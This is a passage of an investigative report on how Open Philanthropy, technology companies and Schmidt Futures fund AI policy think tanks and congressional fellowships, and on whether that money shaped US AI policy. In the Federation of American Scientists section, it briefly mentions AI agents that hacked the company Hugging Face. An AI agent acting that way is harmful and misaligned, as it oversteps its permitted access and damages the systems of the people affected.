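In 2019 Open Philanthropy expected demands for government action on AI to grow, and it wanted officials to have good advice before then. It thought national security officials cared too much about staying ahead of rivals, an argument that came from *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, wrote for CNAS. *Technology Roulette* argues that technological superiority does nothing to prevent accidents. Open Philanthropy had paid to promote the report, and its *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* records $400,352 in September 2018 for outreach that Danzig led.

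The foundation also worried that CSET might draw regulators' attention to AI too soon, since heavy government involvement "could be premature and might be harmful at this time". Four years later, people at two of the think tanks it funded were recommending licenses for AI developers.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55.0 million | Launch, over five years |
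| CSET | January 2021 | $8.0 million | General support |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million | General support, over three years |
| CNAS | Various | $0.6 million | Three small grants on technological risk and military AI |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5.1 million | AI policy and governance, over three years |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training program and research fund |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10.0 million | Biosecurity |
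| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training program, graduate school, China center, research fund |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training program and research fund |
| RAND | 2024 | $5.0 million | At Matheny's discretion |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6.0 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |

These grants total about $102 million for CSET, $39.5 million for RAND and $5.8 million for CNAS. CSET announced its 2021 increase as $42 million, slightly more than the amount in the foundation's records.

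CSET depends on their main donor far more than CNAS does. CSET's largest known grant from another source was $3 million for its cybersecurity project, which the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* dates to March 2022. At CNAS, Good Ventures was the largest foundation donor in the tax filings used by Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*. It gave $3.5 million across 2023 and 2024, more than the Smith Richardson Foundation or the Carnegie Corporation. That is about $1.7 million a year, or 12 percent of the $14.1 million in revenue that InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security* lists for 2024. CNAS could probably survive losing Good Ventures, but CSET would have to shrink drastically or find another donor of the same size.

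RAND gets most of its funding from government contracts, but it acknowledges that donors support much of its AI center's research and that the center picks the topics itself.

### Short fellowships at think tanks

Matheny put the April 2023 gift into a research fund and a new technology policy training program at RAND, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. RAND's technology and security policy fellowship takes anyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals to do research with a RAND mentor, usually for six months, with renewals for up to three years. The effective altruism movement's opportunities board lists the program, in *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, under the same heading as Horizon's, so some applicants are probably self-selected.

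GovAI, an AI governance research group that began at Oxford, runs fellowships in Washington that last about three months. Each fellow completes one research project with a supervisor. Fellows in the June to August 2026 group came from a range of professions, and some were new to the subject, according to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists runs a fellowship for people with a policy idea to develop, which drew 3,700 applicants in 2026. *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) lists topics including testing advanced models for government use, biosecurity and training a workforce for AI safety. To justify the program, the announcement cites that year's incidents, among them AI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Because the program openly selects for one set of problems, an official who meets a fellow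 at least knows what to expect.

None of the three programs places its fellows on congressional staff by default. Fellows leave with a paper and some contacts, and any influence they have comes later, when someone reads the paper or hires them.

### The licensing memo

In April 2023 Alstott wrote a detailed proposal to license the development of advanced AI, which he hoped would "constrain the proliferation" of such systems. In an email on April 19 he told members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar, that he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties". He said it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Politico reported on the email that October in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. RAND confirmed the contents and said Alstott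 wanted discretion because the draft wasn't final.

Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million the same month. The timing proves little, since Alstott very likely held these views before the money arrived. The secrecy is harder to excuse. RAND publishes its formal reports, so people who disagree can answer them, but forty congressional aides had a licensing plan that a small AI developer or a civil rights group could not see or rebut.

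Licensing had many other supporters. Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee, and Paul Scharre of CNAS recommended it in his own work. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* records $116,744 for Scharre's research in 2020. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to adopt licensing. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, included it in their 2023 framework for AI legislation. Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow who had come directly from OpenAI, and his spokesperson wouldn't say whether the fellow was working on it.

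Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing regime would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden the companies with the most resources and leave start-ups alone. Both could be right, because the rules would apply to the leading companies first and then to a smaller company just as it was about to catch up. The companies also disagreed among themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

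### The 2023 executive order and chip controls

Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Its fourth section required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government, and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop safety standards. In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" drafts, mainly for this section. RAND described its part as initial recommendations for some provisions.

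Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny in September 2024 demanding details. Cruz pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made in Senate testimony (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). But Alstott testified on September 19, 2023, less than six weeks before the signing, when officials had presumably drafted much of the order. He may have recommended what he knew they were considering. The letter relies heavily on press reports and wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI.

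Better evidence comes from Matheny, RAND's chief executive. The Washington Examiner quotes him telling an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". He had reasons to exaggerate in front of his staff, but RAND's spokesperson also conceded some involvement. RAND clearly helped with the order, though outsiders cannot tell how much of section 4 would have been different without its help.

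Semafor called Buchanan one of the key architects of the Biden administration's limits on chip sales to China. He told the Washington Examiner that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. As with Senator Banks's chip bill, it's hard to trace the limits to a donor. The Examiner accepts that donors often support people who already agree with them.

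### How the three describe their independence

RAND told Politico that it has "strict guidelines" to stop any funder from influencing its analysis. It had reviewed Matheny's seat on the Anthropic trust for conflicts of interest and considered him a "financially disinterested trustee". CNAS replied that it takes no institutional positions and accepts money only for purposes that fit its mission.

CSET claimed "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations. Dewey Murdick, who succeeded Matheny there, has said that long grants free researchers from short-term deliverables, and this is an advantage over contract work. His colleague Tessa Baker told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that Open Philanthropy could trust CSET to pursue the mission "stated in the letters of the grant agreement". So CSET chooses its own studies, but within a mission agreed with the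 donor.

Nobody has shown that the foundation changed a finding at any of the three. Its influence more plausibly comes earlier, in the choice of which center to build and whom to put in charge. RAND's AI center currently lists AI security, biological threats, computing power and energy among its research areas, but not discrimination or privacy. Other parts of RAND do study present harms, and in April 2024 RAND published a paper on how generative AI could spread disinformation. Cruz quoted that paper in his letter as evidence against RAND.

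### Did catastrophic risk crowd out present harms?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown, made the most specific version of the charge. He told Politico that Congress focuses on a technology only briefly, so "we get one shot", and experts who talk about extinction use it up. RAND's spokesperson answered that analysts can discuss both kinds of risk at the same time. That is true, but it doesn't address his point about legislators' limited attention.

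The record of federal policy from 2023 to 2026 doesn't fit the charge very well.

| Measure | Main concern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework, 2023 | Advanced models | Never became law |
| Executive order, October 2023 | Both advanced models and present harms | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Senate AI roadmap, May 2024 | Mainly research spending | Recommendations only |
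| TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | Present harm | Law |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Cyber abilities of advanced models | Voluntary, with no licensing |
| House bill on shutting down dangerous AI, 2026 | Advanced models | Introduced |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It was the most prominent AI law Congress passed in these years, and it dealt with a harm that already had victims. Its lead sponsors were Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. But the law is narrow, and its subject drew almost no opposition. Congress did not pass bills on discrimination by hiring or lending software.

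Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI "expressly forbids the creation of a new licensing, preclearance, or permitting regime", according to his former AI adviser David Sacks, quoted in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* on the conservative site NewsBusters. Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied Trump in May not to sign the order, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). The White House softened the wording before issuing it, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

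The 2023 executive order on AI was the clearest success for the donor's grantees, and Trump canceled it within hours of taking office. The order also addressed present harms, and Fortune (2025) reported that canceling it threatened efforts to limit the government's own use of tools that discriminate by race, gender or disability.

The White House became concerned about advanced models again in 2026, and the models themselves explain this better than the think tanks do. In April Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human. In June the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two newer models, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. A presidential memorandum that month also addressed present harms by banning the use of advanced AI for unlawful surveillance of citizens,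 according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

These outcomes don't fully rule out crowding out, because advocates of licensing could have used up Congress's attention and still lost. How legislators spent their time is a better test, and there is some evidence on that. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Two of the six were about present harms, one on journalism and the other on election deepfakes, even though Blumenthal was the Senate's leading advocate of licensing.

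Leach found that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. She is an open and strong critic of the industry, but her finding relies on who employed the witnesses, which leaves little room for interpretation. If anyone crowded out researchers who study present harms at these hearings, it was more likely the companies. Raji did attend the Senate's closed forum on AI in September 2023.

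### Studies of the two research communities

Researchers who fear catastrophe usually call their field AI safety, and those who study present harms often call theirs AI ethics. The ethics side complains that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) broke this argument into steps and found the causal ones weak. For example, one step assumes that talk of extinction drives investment in AI, but the release of ChatGPT probably explains both. They agreed that technology executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms.

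Concern about AI catastrophe doesn't seem to distract ordinary people from AI's current harms. Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about extinction raised participants' concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that cites the result, cautions that it leaves open how institutions set agendas and distribute money. A Senate office has limited staff time and may have to choose between the two issues, while a survey respondent can worry about both.

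Ahmed and colleagues observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions for a 2024 ethnography. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes their finding that a small, close-knit group with its own jargon had outsized influence on policy and risked becoming a monoculture.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the two fields are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped which researchers had written together. Among people with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Only 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were linked by five or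 fewer steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the labels at random.

The gap is real but less striking than the first figure suggests. People tend to write papers with others who study the same thing, so any two subjects would show some separation, and the study has no other pair of subjects for comparison. About half of the repeat authors had used terms from both fields. The two researchers also stress that a few well-connected people hold the fields together, because the top 1 percent of authors are on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. But random labels gave 52.9 percent, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with safety or ethics.

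Co-authorship at computer science conferences is also an indirect measure of influence in Washington. Roytburg and Miller deliberately left out citations, which would show whether the two fields read each other, and they didn't look at funding. No study appears to match AI policy researchers to their donors and then to the hearings and briefings where they spoke. Public grant records and witness lists would provide much of the data for one.

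## Science fellowships and technology money: AAAS, TechCongress and Schmidt Futures

Scientific societies were placing experts in Congress almost fifty years before Open Philanthropy paid for its first AI fellows. In 1973, a year after Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society that publishes the journal *Science*, sent seven scientists to congressional offices. Its fellowship program now has more than 4,000 alumni. The program takes people from every field of science and gets the vast majority of its money from the federal government, foundations and nonprofits. Technology companies and their founders began to pay for government staff much later, in one case through AAAS.

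### Fifty years of science fellows

AAAS fellows are scientists with doctorates, or engineers with a master's degree and long experience, who spend a year in government. AAAS's *Program History* puts the 2024–25 class at 281 fellows and the number of partner scientific societies at about 30. The next class had 148, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2025), with 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress. Cuts to federal agencies, which host most of the fellows, are a likelier cause of this 47 percent fall than delays in security clearances, which change the class size for a few months but probably not by this much. The US Agency for International Development, which had hosted fellows under a contract with AAAS, closed in 2025.

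Even after that fall, the AAAS class was about four times the size of Horizon's 2026 cohort. AAAS's *Who We Are* describes a team of 20 with a budget of over $16 million in a period when it supported more than 250 fellows a year. That is about $64,000 per fellow, a third of the cost per fellow in Open Philanthropy's first cohort, which suggests that host agencies or partner societies pay many of the stipends directly.

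The program has so many fields and funders that no donor can steer it toward one problem. But nearly all the fellows are researchers who may return to careers that depend on federal grants. A fellow who works on a research budget is in much the same position as the scientists Senator Bartlett complained about in 1963, though a society of chemists and a society of ecologists will want different things.

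The program's effects are harder to establish than its size. AAAS reports that many fellows stay in policy, but that doesn't show whether an office with a fellow made better decisions than it would have made without one. Weak evaluation is common in this field, including outside policy fellowships. The Rita Allen Foundation's *SciEng Fellowships Report* (2020) covered programs that teach scientists to communicate with the public, and many of the staff interviewed lamented the lack of evaluation and wanted better data. AAAS has had fifty years of applicants, so it is better placed than Horizon to compare its fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

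### The 2023 AI cohort

AAAS rarely organizes fellows around a single issue. It made an exception in 2023 after its chief executive, Sudip Parikh, had dinner with Craig Mundie, a longtime AAAS member. Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, still advised that company's chief executive and was also a strategic adviser to OpenAI. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, Politico, 2023) describes the dinner and what followed. Mundie pointed out that AAAS recruited only one class a year, so Congress, which was already debating AI laws, would not get new specialists until September 2024. He proposed a faster program aimed at Congress.

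AAAS set up the program in about two months, and six fellows started in October. Five had doctorates and two had worked at big technology companies. They went to the Senate Banking Committee and to the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly.

Mundie also sought money from friends who ran technology companies. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia together supplied about 35 percent of the funding, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals, including Mundie, supplied the rest. Google and OpenAI had never given to AAAS before. None of the five companies funded AAAS's main fellowship that year.

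AAAS said it did not let the companies influence who became a fellow or where the fellows worked, and there is no evidence that they tried. But Mundie had already proposed the subject, the branch of government and the timing. A company that expects Congress to regulate it may be content with any technically competent fellow, especially if most competent people have worked in or near the industry. Mundie's defense was that good policy on a new technology requires talking to the people who build it. That argument suits a hearing, where everyone knows who the witness works for, better than it suits a fellowship.

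Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight said that most people would worry if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. The comparison is good but doesn't fit every placement. An AI fellow on the Banking Committee might spend the year on fraud or lending software, where Nvidia has much less at stake than it does in chip controls. An AI fellow for Heinrich or Rounds worked closer to the companies' main concerns, because both senators were helping to write the Senate's AI plan.

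Heinrich and Rounds also already had Horizon fellows. Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 to help start the new cohort, which might otherwise have competed with Horizon's and balanced Open Philanthropy's money with industry's. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the money was left over from general funds and cited the urgent need for AI talent. His explanation is plausible, and the gift may not have affected who was chosen. Still, the two senators had fellows from two programs with a common funder, so the advice they received was less independent than the number of fellows suggests.

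The host offices mostly defended the arrangement. A spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Banking Committee, said Brown would always stand up to industry. A Wyden aide said the senator set the direction of his office's technology work but wanted Congress to have enough money for its own experts. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute complained to Bordelon that technology fellows typically leave within a year or two, so Congress never accumulates the knowledge it needs.

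The cohort has become a regular program. AAAS again had six AI fellows in Congress in 2025–26, recruited for issues such as privacy, intellectual property, employment and innovation. These are mostly present concerns, which is some reassurance to people who feared that companies would use fellows to distract Congress from them. For 2026–27 AAAS renamed the cohort the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI and let people apply directly, as Vanderbilt University School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) announced. AAAS also asked for nominees from industry. An open call is better than recruiting six people in a few weeks, although the companies' employees may be the applicants most likely to hear about it.

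### TechCongress

Travis Moore founded TechCongress in 2015 because he had once had to rely on a company for technical advice. As legislative director for Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, he had to work out a position on a bill about sharing information on cyber threats, and nobody in Congress could answer his questions. Asking a big technology company instead made him "deeply uncomfortable". TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices every year since 2016.

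Its initial funder, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, also came from the technology industry. TechCongress later stopped taking corporate money and now relies on foundations. The Knight Foundation gave $1 million in 2018 and $2.25 million in 2022, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2021). The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists grants of $450,000 each in 2023 and 2026. These grants total $4.15 million over eight years, about a third of what Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023 alone.

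Moore avoids fellowships on specific technologies. He told Bordelon that it was "a red flag" when applicants wanted to work only on cryptocurrency or only on AI. This approach reduces self-selection. It also makes crowding out less likely, since the office can move the fellow to another technical subject when its needs change. But a generalist may know less about AI than a Horizon fellow.

The placements for 2025 fit this policy fairly well. TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2025) describes 14 fellows in Congress, eight of whom had AI among their duties. Others worked on antitrust, the electricity grid or federal computer systems. Seven served with Republicans and six with Democrats. The list does not identify which side the remaining fellow, on the House Judiciary Committee, worked for, but it was presumably the Democrats, since TechCongress promises equal numbers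 for the two parties.

InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation*, a critical profile on a site run by a conservative research group, questions the program's claim to be nonpartisan. It cites Moore's work for a Democrat, the Ford Foundation's early support and TechCongress's commitment to diversity programs, all of which could affect who applies. But equal placement gives Republican offices the same access to fellows, and offices with serious doubts would not keep hosting them. Jim Jordan, a prominent conservative, had a fellow on his Judiciary Committee staff.

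TechCongress made one large exception to its rule against single-subject fellowships in 2024, when it advertised a one-time TechCongress AI Safety Fellowship in executive agencies, with a stipend of $190,000. An independent board was to choose the fellows from anonymized applications. By 2025 they were called AI Security Fellows, and TechCongress listed five at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests advanced models, and one at the Department of Energy. One fellow led the center's work on the security of AI agents, and another led its partnerships with industry. Outside money was therefore paying for people who ran parts of the government's AI testing, as well as for advisers.

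The pipelines also overlap socially. When 16 new TechCongress fellows started orientation in January 2026, Horizon fellows joined them for a tour of Capitol Hill and the event where they met potential hosts (TechCongress 2026). Matt Burtell, who handled AI for Senator Cynthia Lummis in 2025, had earlier published research at CSET. Such overlap is unsurprising in a small field, but it means that advisers from different programs may still belong to the same circles.

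### Fellows who want to stay

Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to remain in Congress and just under a third could. Later figures are consistent with that, showing that 35 of more than 130 fellows placed, or about 27 percent at most, had become full-time congressional staff. If two-thirds of the 130 wanted to stay, roughly 50 people whom Congress had trained left despite wanting to stay. Moore blames tight staff budgets.

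Five of the 14 fellows from 2025 got permanent jobs. Four joined the offices or committees that had hosted them. The fifth, Connor Sandagata, moved from Rounds to Lummis, both Republicans. Montgomery and Nyhan found the same pattern among House aides, who almost never go to work for the other party. Once Congress pays an aide's salary, the aide no longer depends on a donor, so hiring fellows is one of the better ways to keep their expertise without the conflict of interest.

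The Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* (2022) reports that the group ultimately wants Congress to hire technical staff on its own. There has been one clear success. In 2020, TechCongress started a Congressional Digital Service fellowship to help Congress move its work online, and the House then created and funded a permanent digital service. This account comes from TechCongress, but the House's decision to spend its own money is better evidence of value than praise from a host office. A donor who only wanted influence would have had little reason to work toward replacing its fellows with public employees.

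### Sponsored by Google, sponsored by Facebook

In 2023 the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had technology fellows in the offices of two Democrats, Barbara Lee of California and Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, and advertised them as "presented by" Google and Facebook respectively. Both companies said they had no part in choosing the fellows or their offices. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation compared the sponsors' logos to those on racing cars and called the practice probably legal but almost certainly unethical.

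One advantage of the logos is that they show who is paying. An AAAS fellow's biography named a scientific society, although five companies funded a third of the cohort's budget. The Black Caucus fellows have a more obvious conflict of interest, because each depends on a single company, but outsiders can allow for it more easily. Graves nevertheless thought programs such as TechCongress and AAAS were valuable stopgaps while Congress would not pay for its own experts.

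### Schmidt Futures and the White House science office

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, paid for people closer to the president. His philanthropic organization, Schmidt Futures, had ties to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), written for the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, pointed out that Schmidt was also a large investor in AI companies.

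Politico reported in March 2022 that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of two people at Biden's science office, including Marc Aidinoff, who later became its chief of staff. The money passed through a fellowship program that brings outside experts into government for short periods, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. More than a dozen officials in the 140-person office were or had been associates of Schmidt, a finding that the House Republican Conference's *Biden’s Science Office Indirectly Funded by Big Tech Foundation* quoted.

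Under its director, Eric Lander, the office had tried to arrange for the foundation to pay more of its staff, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden’s Science and Technology Office*. Rachel Wallace, then the office's general counsel, said that she and others on the legal team were "increasingly concerned about the influence this organization was able to have". She later filed a whistleblower complaint, and The Daily Beast reported that the White House defended its relationship with the foundation. The lawyers' objection is more persuasive than one from a rival or a political opponent because they worked for the office that wanted the free staff.

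In January 2023 Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to the office's new director about staff paid by outsiders. Grassley (2023) noted that Schmidt Futures was reportedly one of more than twenty backers of the Day One Project, a program of the Federation of American Scientists. But Politico had reported that White House officials sometimes treated the federation and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable sources of money for jobs. If officials think of the money as coming from one person, having many backers does little to limit that person's influence.

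The salaries are well documented, but their effect on policy isn't. Schmidt has argued for more government spending on technology, some of which could reach companies he has invested in. As with the chip controls, many officials with no connection to the donor also wanted the policy, in this case more spending.

### When company donations reach regulators

Federal rulemaking offers better data on this question than congressional offices do, because anyone can comment publicly on a proposed rule and the agency publishes a discussion of the comments with the final rule. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) used these records in *Hall of Mirrors* to examine whether nonprofits echo the companies that fund them.

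They collected comments that organizations filed between 2003 and 2016 and matched them to tax records of gifts from the foundations of large US companies. The sample had 892 companies, of which 532 had a foundation, and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received such gifts and commented at least once. For every pair of a company and a nonprofit, they then estimated

C = β₀ + β₁D + (pair effect) + (year effect) + ε

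C is 1 if the two commented on the same rule in a given year, and D is 1 if the company's foundation gave to the nonprofit in that year or the year before. The pair effect removes whatever is constant about the two, such as the tendency of a drug company and a health charity to comment often on the same rules whether or not money changes hands. β₁ measures whether a pair is more likely to comment on the same rule in the year of a gift or the year after than in its other years.

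The chance that a randomly paired company and nonprofit commented on the same rule in a year was 0.175 percent, and a recent gift raised it by 0.133 percentage points, or 76 percent. The increase was 46 percent in a stricter version that also allowed for years when a particular company or nonprofit was unusually active. In that version, gifts made the year after the comments had no association with them, so the companies were apparently not rewarding nonprofits for commenting.

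Bertrand and colleagues next measured how similar the comments were by comparing their words, giving more weight to rare ones. They used the same method to compare companies' comments with the agency's discussion of the final rule. The intervals below come from their standard errors.

| After a recent gift | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Company and nonprofit comment on the same rule | 76% more likely | 33% to 119% |
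| Their comments use similar wording | 6.1% of a standard deviation closer | −0.8% to 13% |
| Agency's discussion resembles the company's comment | 16% of a standard deviation closer | 6% to 26% |
| Agency names the company in its discussion | 33% more often | 3% to 73% |

The last two rows compare companies whose recent grantees commented on a rule with companies that commented on the same rule without such support. Controlling for the companies' lobbying spending did not change the result.

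There is strong evidence that donations lead nonprofits to comment, but weaker evidence that they change what nonprofits say, because the confidence interval for wording includes zero. The citation result covers only agencies that regularly name commenters. For all agencies, the estimates were much smaller and some were not significant. An agency's discussion can also resemble a comment because the agency is rejecting it at length. At a minimum, the companies got more of the regulator's attention.

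The researchers offer two explanations. Nonprofits may change their comments in return for money, or companies may give to nonprofits that already agree with them and help them speak. Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which promotes access to housing credit for low-income families. The next year both warned regulators that strict mortgage standards would shut out borrowers. The institute had good reason to believe this without the bank's money. But even if nobody changed their mind, a regulator who didn't know about the gift would have counted two independent opinions.

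### How far this applies to fellows

The result fits the organizations that run fellowships better than the fellows. A nonprofit that wants another grant next year has a reason to please its donor. A fellow has a fixed salary for the year and answers to a member of Congress, and none of the five companies could stop funding an individual AAAS fellow. AAAS, however, would presumably like Google and OpenAI to give again. Any pressure would probably affect how it designs the program and whom it recruits, long before fellows begin their work.

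The second explanation, in which donors support people who already agree with them, applies more easily because it doesn't require anyone to change their views. But it does require the donor to choose the recipient, which the companies say they didn't do at AAAS. TechCongress goes further by refusing their money. Schmidt's case is closer to the study, since officials had personal connections with him and the office sought his money for particular staff.

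There are also reasons to expect smaller effects. Bertrand and colleagues found that nonprofits focused on research or policy commented more than average but responded less to donations, although this result was only marginally significant. Scientists with doctorates may be similarly hard to influence. On the other hand, the study excludes companies' direct gifts and large gifts by their executives, which would include Schmidt's philanthropy, because neither is traceable. The sample also excludes mission-driven funders like Open Philanthropy, which have no product to protect.

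A similar study of fellows is possible. AAAS, TechCongress and Horizon publish many of their placements, and congressional letters, bills and hearing questions are public. Researchers could compare each office's positions before, during and after a fellowship to see whether they moved toward those of the fellow's funders. The six fellows of the 2023 cohort are far too few, but TechCongress's 130 and AAAS's decades of congressional fellows might be enough. The study would still miss private memos, where a fellow's influence is likely to be greatest.

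## Competing AI pipelines: industry, conservatives, civil society and the Tony Blair Institute

Horizon, AAAS and TechCongress each give an office an extra staff member for a year or so. Other groups teach existing staff about AI over lunch or fly them out to meet companies. Foundations pay advocates outside government, and the Tony Blair Institute sends governments whole teams of advisers. Competition among these groups could keep one donor's outlook from dominating, if their outlooks differ and officials listen to more than one of them.

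### Courses for conservative staff

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) told Transformer that technical talent in politics is scarce, "especially on the right". To address this, FAI runs an eight-week course for conservatives who already work in Washington. Each round takes about 20 people, who attend weekly sessions and a weekend retreat and write a two-page memo. They keep their jobs and can receive a $1,500 stipend. Topics include chips and competition with China, energy, jobs, and AI's effects on children and families.

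The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* lists 38 current and former fellows. Fifteen work in Congress, including three on the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, and six work in federal agencies or the White House. The stipends for a whole round total at most $30,000, less than a quarter of one mid-level Horizon fellow's salary. Because the fellows already have salaries, their careers don't depend on a donor, but their offices also get no extra labor. The course changes only the aides' knowledge and contacts.

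The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) has since renamed the course the Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship, using the Trump administration's new term for AI. FAI seeks applicants who can "engage seriously with competing perspectives", but they must still be conservatives. The listed speakers include Palantir's chief technology officer and a National Security Council official.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) competes with Horizon but has received money from Coefficient Giving, which launched Horizon. FAI's *About* page also lists conservative foundations such as Sarah Scaife and Bradley among its donors, along with Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The page does not match donors to programs, so it does not show who funded the course.

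In June 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the Foundation for American Innovation $552,500 for work "intended to improve AI safety" (*Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy*). It later gave another $423,500 for the same purpose, apparently as a parting payment (*Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant*). Open Philanthropy was probably looking for conservatives who took AI safety seriously, a narrower aim than supporting a rival.

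Still, FAI's people have disagreed with Open Philanthropy's other grantees. Jason Matheny of RAND and Paul Scharre of CNAS recommended licensing AI developers, while FAI's Dean Ball argued for voluntary testing agreements. Trump's June 2026 order took the voluntary approach. FAI's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) lists the order among its successes and says it reflects "the case Dean has made". This claim of influence is as hard to test as those about Horizon, since powerful people were lobbying Trump against any order at all.

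The AI Policy Leadership Network, which FAI runs jointly with CNAS and Horizon, is for more senior people. It brings together almost 40 professionals from the executive branch, Congress, think tanks and industry for private dinners, and its first cohort traveled to San Francisco to meet AI developers. FAI and Horizon also planned a joint workshop for August 2026, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) notes that many past participants went on to the fellowships of both organizations. An official who checks what a Horizon fellow said with an FAI alumnus may therefore be asking someone who went to the same workshop.

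The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also teaches congressional staff, on six Thursday evenings. R Street's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* promises a "market-oriented lens". On the center-left, former Obama and Biden officials started the American Innovation Policy Forum in July 2026. Its fellows were to begin briefing lawmakers in the autumn, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026).

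### Company tours

Industry groups reach congressional staff by paying for their travel. During the August 2025 recess, aides went on sponsored trips that included Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. Moore (2025) pointed out in *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* that the agendas of such trips typically omit watchdog groups.

In May 2026, the ITI Institute, the nonprofit arm of a technology trade association, flew a dozen aides to Austin for three days, where they met executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that the group included senior counsels from the House subcommittee that oversees AI. It also included the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force.

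Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft bill that would bar states from passing new AI rules for three years. The trade association praised it. A policy counsel at the watchdog group Public Citizen objected that it would keep states from responding to harms that consumers already face.

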